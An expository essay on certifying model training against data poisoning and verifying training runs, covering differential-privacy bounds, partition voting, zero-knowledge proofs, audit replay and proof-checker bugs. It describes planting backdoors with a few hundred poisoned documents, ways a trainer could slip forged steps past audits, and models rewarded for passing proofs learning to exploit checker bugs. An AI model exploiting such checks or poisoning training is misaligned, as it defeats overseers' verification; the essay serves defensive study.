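Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × P₀ + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) × δ

The sum in brackets has k terms, and the last is the largest. A procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is therefore (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ)-private for k records.

Google's *VaultGemma* has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a single record. δ rises to about 0.59 for 11 records and about 4.7 for 12. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing for 12 or more records. The version of the rule that *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) applies to poisoning adds up the terms exactly, but this only raises the threshold from 12 records to 13.

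The first term becomes useless even sooner for rare behaviours. If a clean model has a one-in-a-million chance of the unwanted behaviour, e^(2k) × P₀ passes 1 at k = 7. VaultGemma's guarantee also applies per sequence of 1,024 tokens. The 250 poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens each, so they would fill at least 411 sequences.

Better accounting solves part of the problem. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) analyses the whole group directly instead of one record at a time. If each record enters a batch independently with probability q, the number of the attacker's records in a batch follows a binomial distribution, from which one can calculate the privacy loss. In an example with 2,000 training steps, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, because the older rule required values of δ too small for the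 software to handle. Ganesh's method does not need such small values.

It can't make ε small, though. Ganesh treats k times the one-record ε as a lower limit on the true ε for a group of k records. By that measure, the ε for 411 sequences would be at least 822 for VaultGemma. To bring the group's ε down to 2, Google would have needed an ε of about 0.005 for each sequence, which requires far more noise.

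Clipping and noise may well stop many real attacks on VaultGemma even when the bound guarantees nothing, but that would have to be tested.

### An interval around every weight

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, calculate bounds on the weights the attacker could produce. They replace each weight with an interval containing every value it could take, and recompute the interval after every update. The order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate must be the same in all the runs considered.

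Take a model with one weight w, which starts at 0. The loss on a record with target y is (w − y)²/2, so the gradient is w − y. Each batch has ten records, all with a target of 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. Without an attack, the average gradient in the first step is −0.5, so w moves to 0.5 and stays there.

Now let the attacker replace one record in each batch with anything at all. As in DP-SGD, the program must clip the gradients, in this case to between −1 and 1. In the first step, the nine honest gradients add up to −4.5 and the attacker's adds between −1 and 1. The average is between −0.55 and −0.35, so

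0.35 ≤ w ≤ 0.55

In the second step, an honest gradient w − 0.5 can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.05. Nine of them add up to between −1.35 and 0.45, and with the attacker's record the average is between −0.235 and 0.145. The new lower end is 0.35 − 0.145 and the new upper end is 0.55 + 0.235, so

0.205 ≤ w ≤ 0.785

If the model answers "yes" whenever w is above 0.2, this proves that the attacker can't change the answer. If the threshold is 0.3, the answer is still safe because the attacker can't push w below 0.385, but the method can't certify it. The method's bound is too loose because it pairs the lowest weight with the highest gradient, while in this model a low weight always has a low gradient. Looseness of this kind accumulates with every step.

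Exact calculation is possible for tiny models. Sosnin and colleagues trained a 10-parameter model on 128 points and let the attacker flip one label. The intervals had a total width of 340 and took about 2 seconds to compute. Solving the whole training run as one optimisation problem reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

For larger models, the team used intervals, which usually made training take less than twice as long. In one test, they fine-tuned the last layer of a small network on retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 images, half of them from a disease category whose labels the attacker could change. The guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning only when the attacker could mislabel about 600 of those 3,000 images. But the guarantees got weaker as networks became wider or deeper, and the intervals were especially loose for the usual loss for choosing among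 many classes, which language models also use. The method is therefore far from covering the pretraining of a language model.

### Dividing the data and counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit an attacker's influence by training many separate models. A fixed rule assigns each record to one part of the data, a separate model trains on each part, and the final answer is the one that gets the most votes from the models. Adding a record can therefore change only one model, whatever the record contains.

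Suppose ten models sort emails, and seven vote "spam" and three "not spam". Changing one model can make the vote 6 to 4, and changing two can make it 5 to 5. The certificate therefore covers two added or removed records if ties go to "spam", and one if they go to "not spam". In general, k changes can't alter the result if the winner leads by more than 2k votes.

The proof assumes that one bad record gives the attacker complete control of a model, so it needs no premise about how gradient descent turns data into behaviour. But the rule for assigning records to parts must depend only on the record itself. If the program put the first thousand records in the first part, the next thousand in the second and so on, adding one record at the start would shift records between all the parts. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sorted the data and fixed the random seeds. Determinism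 takes extra care on a GPU, where the order of additions can vary between runs.

An implementation proof would also have to cover the steps before the data is divided. If a pipeline first removes near-copies from the whole dataset, an attacker could add a slightly altered copy of a legitimate page and cause the program to delete the original. If the copy and the original belong to different parts, the one added record changes two models.

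On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the answer for at least half of the test images would stay the same even if more than 500 training images were added or removed. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the figure was nine. Sosnin and colleagues compared their intervals with this voting method on MNIST when the attacker could only change labels. Voting gave stronger guarantees in every test, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the intervals took a few seconds.

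The certificate also covers inputs that contain a trigger, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. The models vote on the input with the trigger included, and the winning answer's lead determines how many poisoned records that answer can withstand. The certificate does not protect against a phrase that would fool a model trained on clean data.

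More parts allow a larger certificate but leave each model with less to learn from. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that no defence can escape this trade-off. If the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, they conjecture that a training set of N records can withstand a number of poisoned records at most proportional to N/n. They proved this for several simple tasks. A common pattern that a model can learn from 1,000 examples could thus be quite safe in a dataset of a billion, while a fact that appears in only a handful of records could never be. If the conjecture is right, voting is already close to optimal, apart from a constant factor, and better defences will have to come from models that learn from fewer examples. (The team doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 just by showing the models varied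 versions of each image.)

To withstand 250 changed documents, a developer with 15 trillion training tokens would have to split them among at least 500 models, and the models would all have to agree. The developer would then have 500 small models instead of one very capable one, because each would get 30 billion tokens, enough for 1.5 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

Those 500 models would probably be much safer than the certificate shows. The certificate assumes that a single document can take over a model, but Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 for models of about this size. If each model required 250, an attacker would need more than 62,000 documents to control a majority.

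### Certificates for generated text

Voting on whole answers doesn't work well for language models, because two models rarely write exactly the same long reply. If they vote on each token instead, a change to an early token alters the context for all the later ones, so a separate certificate for each token isn't enough to certify the whole reply.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) gave the first certificates for this case. All the models vote on each token in turn, adding the winner to the text before the next vote. As long as an attacker can't change any token up to a given point, the context stays the same, so the smallest certificate among those tokens covers all the text up to that point.

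A reply is called stable if changing at most k training records cannot alter any of its tokens, and valid if no such change can produce a particular harmful output. Stability is often more than a developer needs, since a reply that begins "Unfortunately" may be just as good as one that begins "Sorry".

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. Nine choose "Sorry", eight "Unfortunately" and three "Sure". Changing one model is enough to replace "Sorry" with "Unfortunately", so the word isn't stable even for k = 1. To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to take votes from both other words. After three changes, "Sure" has six votes and the others can have seven each, so "Sure" still loses. The reply is therefore valid for k = 3 with respect to "Sure".

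In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools, each on a separate 100 of the 50,000 training examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change which tool the models voted for. The models picked the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. A wrong choice can also get a large certificate if enough of the models agree on it. One GPU took 150 seconds to produce a response from all 500 models, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model.

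They also trained three models on human preferences between pairs of replies, with the data split into 20 parts. The table shows the average number of tokens they could certify by simple voting. For validity, they used the less safe reply in the dataset as the harmful output.

| Model | Stable, 1 change | Stable, 9 changes | Valid, 1 change | Valid, 9 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 6.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 9.2 |
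| Gemma2-2B | 5.8 | 0.3 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.3 | 0.5 | 25.4 | 8.6 |

Voting did much better than one would expect from these numbers against an actual attack that altered about 10% of the preference data. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models but never more than 6% of the time on the groups of 20.

Validity has the same weakness as a filter for listed terms. A certificate that rules out one harmful sentence doesn't rule out a paraphrase of it. This matters less for the tool-calling agent, because there is a complete list of the calls it could make.

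More seriously, the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model. If someone had used 250 web pages to implant a backdoor in that model, all 500 could inherit it. They would then give the same bad answer, and because they agreed, that answer would receive the largest possible certificate.

### Deleting records

A person may ask a developer to remove their data from a trained model. This raises the same question as poisoning, except that D′ is the original dataset without certain records. Removal is easier to bound than replacement because the calculation no longer includes an attacker's arbitrary gradients. In the one-weight example, deleting one of the ten identical records does not change the trained weight.

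Exact unlearning means producing the model that training would have produced without the deleted records. Retraining from scratch achieves this but takes a great deal of computation for a large model. SISA divides the data among separate models, much as Levine and Feizi do, so the developer retrains only the models that used the deleted records. With 500 equal parts, deleting one record means repeating about 0.2% of the training. Approximate unlearning requires only that the result be statistically close to a retrained model. Differentially private training meets this requirement automatically, within the limits of group privacy.

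Sosnin and colleagues suggest using certificates to keep a model online while deletion requests accumulate. If an answer would be the same after removing any n records, the developer can keep giving that answer until the number of requests reaches n. The guarantee covers only the answers, so it doesn't help if the developer publishes the weights, which still depend on the deleted records.

Exact unlearning cannot be defined by the final weights alone, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Suppose training sets a single weight to the average of the targets, and the records are 1, 2 and 3, so the weight is 2. If the owner of record 3 asks for its deletion, retraining on 1 and 2 would give 1.5. But if the definition only required weights that could have come from data without record 3, a developer could leave the weight at 2 and still meet it, because training on record 2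 alone would also give 2.

Conversely, a developer can do everything a deletion request requires and end up with exactly the same weight. If the owner of record 2 asks for deletion, retraining on 1 and 3 gives a weight of 2 again.

The definition therefore has to refer to the procedure. A deletion procedure U is exact if, for every dataset D and record r in it,

U(A(D), D, r) has the same probability distribution as A(D without r)

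An implementation proof for SISA would show that the program discards every model that used r and retrains it without r, and that r can't affect the result in any other way. For example, r could still affect the result through a tokeniser or quality filter built from the whole dataset. The owner of the record would also need evidence that the developer ran this program, which the weights alone can't provide.

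## Evidence that a particular training run followed its declared program

A developer can publish a training program, prove that it is differentially private, and then run a different one. Developers have a motive to do this because the noise that protects people's records also makes the model worse. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) cites a finding that one component of Apple's privacy framework uploaded data with differential privacy disabled.

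Outsiders need evidence that the declared program ran on the declared data and produced the model being offered. Repeating the run is rarely practical, and it would require the developer to give them the data and weights.

### What queries can't establish

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor can't establish any privacy guarantee by testing the models a training algorithm produces. For every private training algorithm, there is another that gives no such guarantee, and no practical number of queries can tell the two apart. This holds whether the auditor queries a finished model or submits datasets to a training service and inspects the models that come back. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

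Queries can still refute a claim, as when auditors measured a higher ε than Opacus had reported. But the claim could have been false even if the auditors had found no discrepancy, so an auditor needs evidence about the training itself to confirm it.

### Fixing the record in advance

A cryptographic hash function computes a fingerprint, or hash, of a file, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset before training therefore can't later present a different dataset as the original. The published hash is called a commitment. If an outsider might guess the content, the developer can keep it secret by hashing it together with a long random number.

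With a single hash of the whole dataset, an auditor would need all the data to check one document. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. For documents a, b, c and d, the developer publishes

root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

To show that c is in the dataset, the developer reveals c, H(d) and the hash of the left-hand pair, and the auditor recomputes the root. For a billion documents, this takes about 30 hashes.

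A hash chain does something similar for events. The entry for each training step includes the previous entry's hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

Changing the record of step 5 changes h₅ and every hash after it, so a developer who has already published a later hash can't rewrite step 5 unnoticed.

But the record may have been false from the start. A developer can commit to one dataset and train on another, or write a consistent chain for a run that never happened. Verification therefore requires evidence connecting the record to the actual computation.

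### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on committed inputs gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about the inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a single gradient step, on a batch from the committed dataset, turns the weights with hash h₀ into the weights with hash h₁. The auditor would not see the batch or the weights.

To make such a proof, a program rewrites the computation as a huge system of equations and proves that the developer knows numbers that satisfy them all. The proof is fast to check but slow to produce. According to Ge and colleagues, proving private training can take over 1,000 times as much work as the training itself, even for a model with only 10 million parameters.

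Proving a DP-SGD run takes an especially large amount of computation because the proof has to cover the random choice of every batch and the gradient at every step. Bell and colleagues chose a training method that is easier to check. It solves a short series of minimisation problems, each with a penalty for moving far from the previous solution, and adds noise to each solution. The proof checks that the gradient at each solution is close to zero, so it doesn't have to cover the search for the minimum. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)² and the developer's answer is w = 3.001, the gradient there is 0.002, which shows that the answer is close to the minimum. For n records and d weights, the proof covers n gradients and about d × log₂ n noise values.

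The test used logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a dataset the size of MNIST. Verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method that checked DP-SGD. The new method requires a convex loss, so it doesn't work for language models.

Other researchers have proved steps of language-model fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The developer commits to a list of data sources, licences and quotas, and the proof covers the choice of batches as well as the updates. The paper reports that each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove and the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Other systems are slower. VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds per step on a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge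 verification for frontier AI training is possible*. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take almost three days.

Both systems use fixed-point instead of floating-point numbers because their proofs need exact arithmetic. The proofs therefore cover a computation that rounds differently from ordinary training. Both systems also start from an existing model, and the proofs don't cover its pretraining.

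### A proposal for frontier pretraining

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to verify the pretraining of a model the size of Llama 3 405B. Before the run, the developer commits to the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. During the run, the GPUs hash six tensors per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. Network taps controlled by the auditor separately hash the traffic between machines. Without the taps, the developer could fill the chain with hashes from an invented run.

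The auditor then picks steps, tensors and individual entries at random. The developer repeats the relevant computation and proves in zero knowledge that these entries are correct, including the GPU's rounding. If a fraction f of a tensor's entries are wrong, the probability that k random samples miss them all is

(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 samples all miss the change is about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, the samples miss it 99.5% of the time.

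The team estimates that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Most of that comes from making the GPUs produce identical results each time, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown could be worse when chips split a matrix multiplication between them, because existing settings that make their exchanges repeatable cut communication speed by 64% or more. A custom kernel might avoid this. The proofs would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million run. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would pay for complete proofs of 10 steps and about 10,600 smaller checks. Each complete proof would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs.

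Nobody has built such a verification system, though the paper's title calls it possible. The team expects a deployable prototype to take about 36 months and lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation in zero knowledge in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done for a language model with even a million parameters. The taps also can't capture traffic between chips inside the same machine. A run of this size would suffer roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, and a dishonest developer could disguise deliberate changes as more of them. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training at several sites, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

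### Recording every step and replaying a few

Liu and Sharma (*Training Witnesses*, 2026) built a system that works today on smaller models. At every training step, a recording program writes an entry in a signed hash chain. The entry contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after the step. After the entry is written, a random draw that the trainer can't predict determines whether to replay the step. In a replay, the program runs the declared update again from the same starting point and compares the results. People can later check the certificate on a single processor core without repeating any training.

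The chain also contains hashes of every passage of a certain length, so anyone who has a text can search for it in the declared data. The search finds only exact matches, not paraphrases. The system measures the size of the update program, because a developer could otherwise hide training data in it.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

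If a replay always exposes a bad step, the probability of missing all k bad steps at a replay rate of 1% is 0.99ᵏ. The table compares replay rates of 1% and 10%.

| Bad steps | Chance of missing them all at 1% | Chance of missing them all at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | Less than one in a trillion |

In a run of 450,000 steps, like that of the largest K2 model, 300 bad steps would be less than 0.1% of the total, and replaying 1% of the steps would probably catch at least one of them. The same replay would miss a single bad step 99% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would require replaying 95% of the run.

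Liu and Sharma proved a weaker bound than this formula gives. A replay compares the fingerprints and the optimiser's state, but it directly compares only one randomly chosen weight. If a change affected 1% of the weights and left the fingerprint and the optimiser's state as they should be, a replay would expose it only 1% of the time. With 1% of steps replayed, 300 such changes would all escape detection with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. Such changes may be hard to find in practice. When Liu and Sharma searched for them by optimising directly against the fingerprint of a 100-million-parameter model, the fingerprint still detected every change that meaningfully altered the model's output.

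The formula also holds only if the trainer gets one attempt. A trainer who could discard failed runs would need about 20 attempts on average to get 300 bad steps past the draw. Rewinding to just before each replayed step and trying again would take far less compute. Liu and Sharma therefore treat an abandoned run as a failure. That rule would be hard to apply to a run like K2's, which the developers restarted many times for legitimate reasons, so an auditor would need to examine the discarded branches too.

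Finally, the recording program runs on the trainer's own computer. In the fast version, its only protection is that its code is scrambled, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code or modify it. This assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, which is one of their intended uses, but it is much harder to justify when the trainer is a wealthy company or a government.

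### Catching a single bad step

If nothing limits the size of an update, one bad step can replace the entire model with another. Even a step of normal size has room for an attack. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used contain about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 1% of one batch in the largest K2 model's pretraining. (They scattered the documents across the whole run, so putting them all in one batch might not work.)

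Some checks take little enough compute to run at every step. A program can compare the hash of each batch with the committed dataset and reject any update that moves the weights further than a fixed limit. The hash check catches an undeclared batch, but not a trainer who declares one batch and uses another. Besides replaying randomly chosen steps, auditors can replay every step where the loss or the weights changed unusually.

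Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, studied training on computers with many different owners, each handling a few of the model's layers. They argue that random checks fail here because some attacks can damage a run within a few steps. Their monitors instead compare every message between groups of layers with a running average of earlier messages. In experiments with models of up to 4 billion parameters, the monitors caught strong attacks more often than weak ones.

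A strong attack here means one that raises the loss, so this kind of monitor could miss a backdoor, which may hardly affect the loss. If a small change in one step passes all these checks, only testing the finished model with the trigger, or something close to it, might still reveal the change. The alternative is to control the computation at every step, which requires trusted hardware.

### Attested hardware

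A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program in the enclave. An outsider who trusts the chip's maker can use the attestation to check which program is running.

If a whole training run happened inside enclaves, the attestation would cover every step. But Ge and colleagues note that only the newest GPUs, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support this. Older chips such as the A100 have no enclave. Training language models with DP-SGD entirely inside a CPU's enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on ordinary GPUs.

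Ge and colleagues therefore divided the work between an ordinary GPU, which computes and clips the gradients, and the CPU's enclave, which holds the official copy of the model, adds the noise and makes the updates. The enclave also recomputes a random selection of the GPU's results. This added only 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time for language models.

In this design, a dishonest trainer can't reduce the noise but can have the GPU return forged gradients. GPUs and CPUs round differently, so the enclave has to tolerate small discrepancies even when the gradients are computed honestly. A trainer could exploit that tolerance by pushing every gradient a little in the same direction, so the enclave keeps a running total of the discrepancies it finds and limits its size.

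Rare forgeries can still go undetected. The team simulated a company that uses them to steer its private model towards a more accurate, non-private one. With fewer than 50 forged steps (at most 1% of the run), the model gained little or no accuracy and leaked no measurable extra information about its training data. Clipping helps by limiting how much each forged step can change the model. The experiments didn't test whether forged steps could plant a backdoor.

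Attestation can also give a finished model a signed record of its origin. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype called AICert, which uses a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the machine's software at startup, then helps produce a certificate that links the training code and data to the resulting weights. The prototype covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

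Aguirre and Millet suggest that such a certificate could show that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, but they acknowledge that the project doesn't detect poisoned data. The certificate can show that the program used only the declared dataset, and it would be just as valid if that dataset contained poisoned documents.

### Insiders, treaties and audits

Protection against insiders may be the easiest use of these methods. A company that fears a rogue employee can already see its own data and weights, so it doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. A separate team could keep the hash chain and replay randomly chosen steps on machines that the training engineers can't access. If someone later swapped the final weights, the hash of the new weights would not match the one recorded in the chain.

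International agreements are harder because rival countries want to keep their models secret. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models that may pose systemic risk, and it relies on developers to report how much computation they used. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, every proof would include a running total:

total(t) = total(t − 1) + operations in step t

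The proof is valid only if the total stays below a limit the developer declared in advance. Large violations would be easy to catch. A developer who secretly trained on twice the declared amount of data would use undeclared batches in half of the steps, so seven random checks would all miss them with probability 1/2⁷, or less than 1%. The team estimates that enforcing a limit on computation would cost only $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

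However, the proof covers only the declared run. The developer could do another run in a data centre without taps, or take the certified weights there and continue training. A treaty would also need a way to find undeclared computing power, such as inspections. Attested hardware is another problem for treaties, because a few companies make the chips and a country may not trust a rival's suppliers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

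Some audits may not need the history of the training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions. The developer then proves in zero knowledge what score the committed model achieves, so it can't adapt the model to the test or substitute a better one. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof doesn't show what training data the developer used, but it could give an auditor a trustworthy score on a safety test without access to the weights. Users would still need evidence that the service they use runs the same weights.

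### If the cryptography fails

All of these methods assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve. If someone could find two datasets with the same hash, a commitment would no longer tie the developer to either one. If someone could forge the signatures, they could produce a certificate for a run that never happened.

AI systems have started to undermine assumptions of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

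In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

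Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether any existing method for certifying training relies on the affected algorithms. Old certificates could also be affected, since anyone who learned to forge a signature could backdate it. Developers can guard against this by signing their certificates again with a newer scheme while the old one is still secure. Replacing a hash function takes more work, because developers need to have kept the original data and training records and must hash them again.

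## What the proofs take on trust and what they cost

Signatures and hash chains can show that a verified program ran, but the proof about that program still relies on things that nobody has proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were found in the protocols that the proofs covered.

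### Bugs in proof checkers

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number N and repeatedly halve it when it is even or replace it with 3N + 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

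Lean's creator explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean users can define new kinds of data in terms of existing ones, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. In some of these nested definitions, the kernel dropped certain parameters before checking them. A malformed expression in one of those parameters could lead to a proof of False, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on July 28, and the Lean team pushed a fix an hour after his report. An ordinary Lean file couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean checks definitions before passing them to the kernel, but a malicious program could send a malformed definition directly to the kernel.

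A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, also accepted the disproof. It might have caught the error if not for an unrelated bug that had only just been discovered. The disproof exploited both bugs in the same place. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

A second checker makes an undetected error less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth much. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Several cases appeared two days later, when Daniel Selsam, who led Certigrad and now works at OpenAI, used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura, nanoda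 caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe a later bug whose false proof nanoda also accepted.

In October, Lean added a kernel called con-leche, along with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Lean therefore also includes a Rust version with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

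Other verification software can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. SMT solvers must also be trusted unless they produce proofs that a smaller program can check. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in a popular solver that could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs.

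In December 2025, Kleppmann considered it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. That assumption is still reasonable for honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to trigger a bug in the checker's kernel. It is less safe for a model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded whenever its proof passes, because training would reinforce any exploit the model found.

### From the proved model to the running program

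Many proofs are about a model of a program, written in a formal language, and someone has to make sure that the model matches the program. AI systems often write models that don't match. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original paper on Raft, the protocol Etcd uses. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the frontier AI systems in the benchmark, the formal models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

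A translator with fixed rules is safer than an AI model because correcting one rule corrects every program that uses it. Developers can also find some mismatches between the formal model and the real program by running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

The compiler is the next thing the proofs take on trust. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used randomly generated programs to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Some made the compiler crash, while others made it silently produce a wrong program. The team also tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, for about six years of processor time. They found no bugs that produced wrong programs in the verified part, but found some in parts that the proof didn't cover at the time.

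The compiler doesn't have to be trusted if the proof is about the machine code it produces. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved security properties of the encryption library used by the messaging app Signal, in the machine code for a common family of ARM processors. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that such proofs still depend on large models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, which can contain mistakes. The proofs also cover ordinary processors, while most of the arithmetic in training happens on GPUs.

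### Drivers and chips

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed in *LeftoverLocals* that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, a program could read data that another program had left in the chip's fast local memory. An attacker on the same machine could use this to reconstruct a language model's replies to another user. A proof that a GPU kernel never reveals restricted data would not have prevented the leak, because the system could still fail to clear the memory after a correct kernel had run.

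Chips can also compute wrongly without reporting an error. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing files at Facebook to a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used this calculation in working out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost them. The same processor gave correct results for many other inputs.

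*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 419 unexpected problems interrupted training during 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, but that counts only the cases somebody noticed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 cases for a run of this size.

A program can check a matrix multiplication for such errors without repeating it. To check that C = AB, it chooses a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether

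Cr = A(Br)

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C should have the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50. For r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but the faulty Cr is (41, 97), so the test detects the error. The test would miss this error for r = (1, 0), but in exact arithmetic a wrong product passes at most half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 independent tests is less than one in a million. For large matrices, even 20 tests take much less work than the multiplication. With floating-point numbers, the test has to allow for rounding, so a small enough hardware error can still pass.

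### How to read "checked in Lean"

Even with perfect tools and hardware, a proof establishes only what its formal statement means. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematicians' blog Xena Project, recommends asking some questions before believing that Lean has confirmed a result, especially if AI wrote the code.

The first thing the proofs take on trust is that the formal statement matches the claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

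A formal statement can also look right but fail to express the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates it by requiring, in effect, that p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 + 3 − 20 as 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the misstated condition for every even number from 6 up. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

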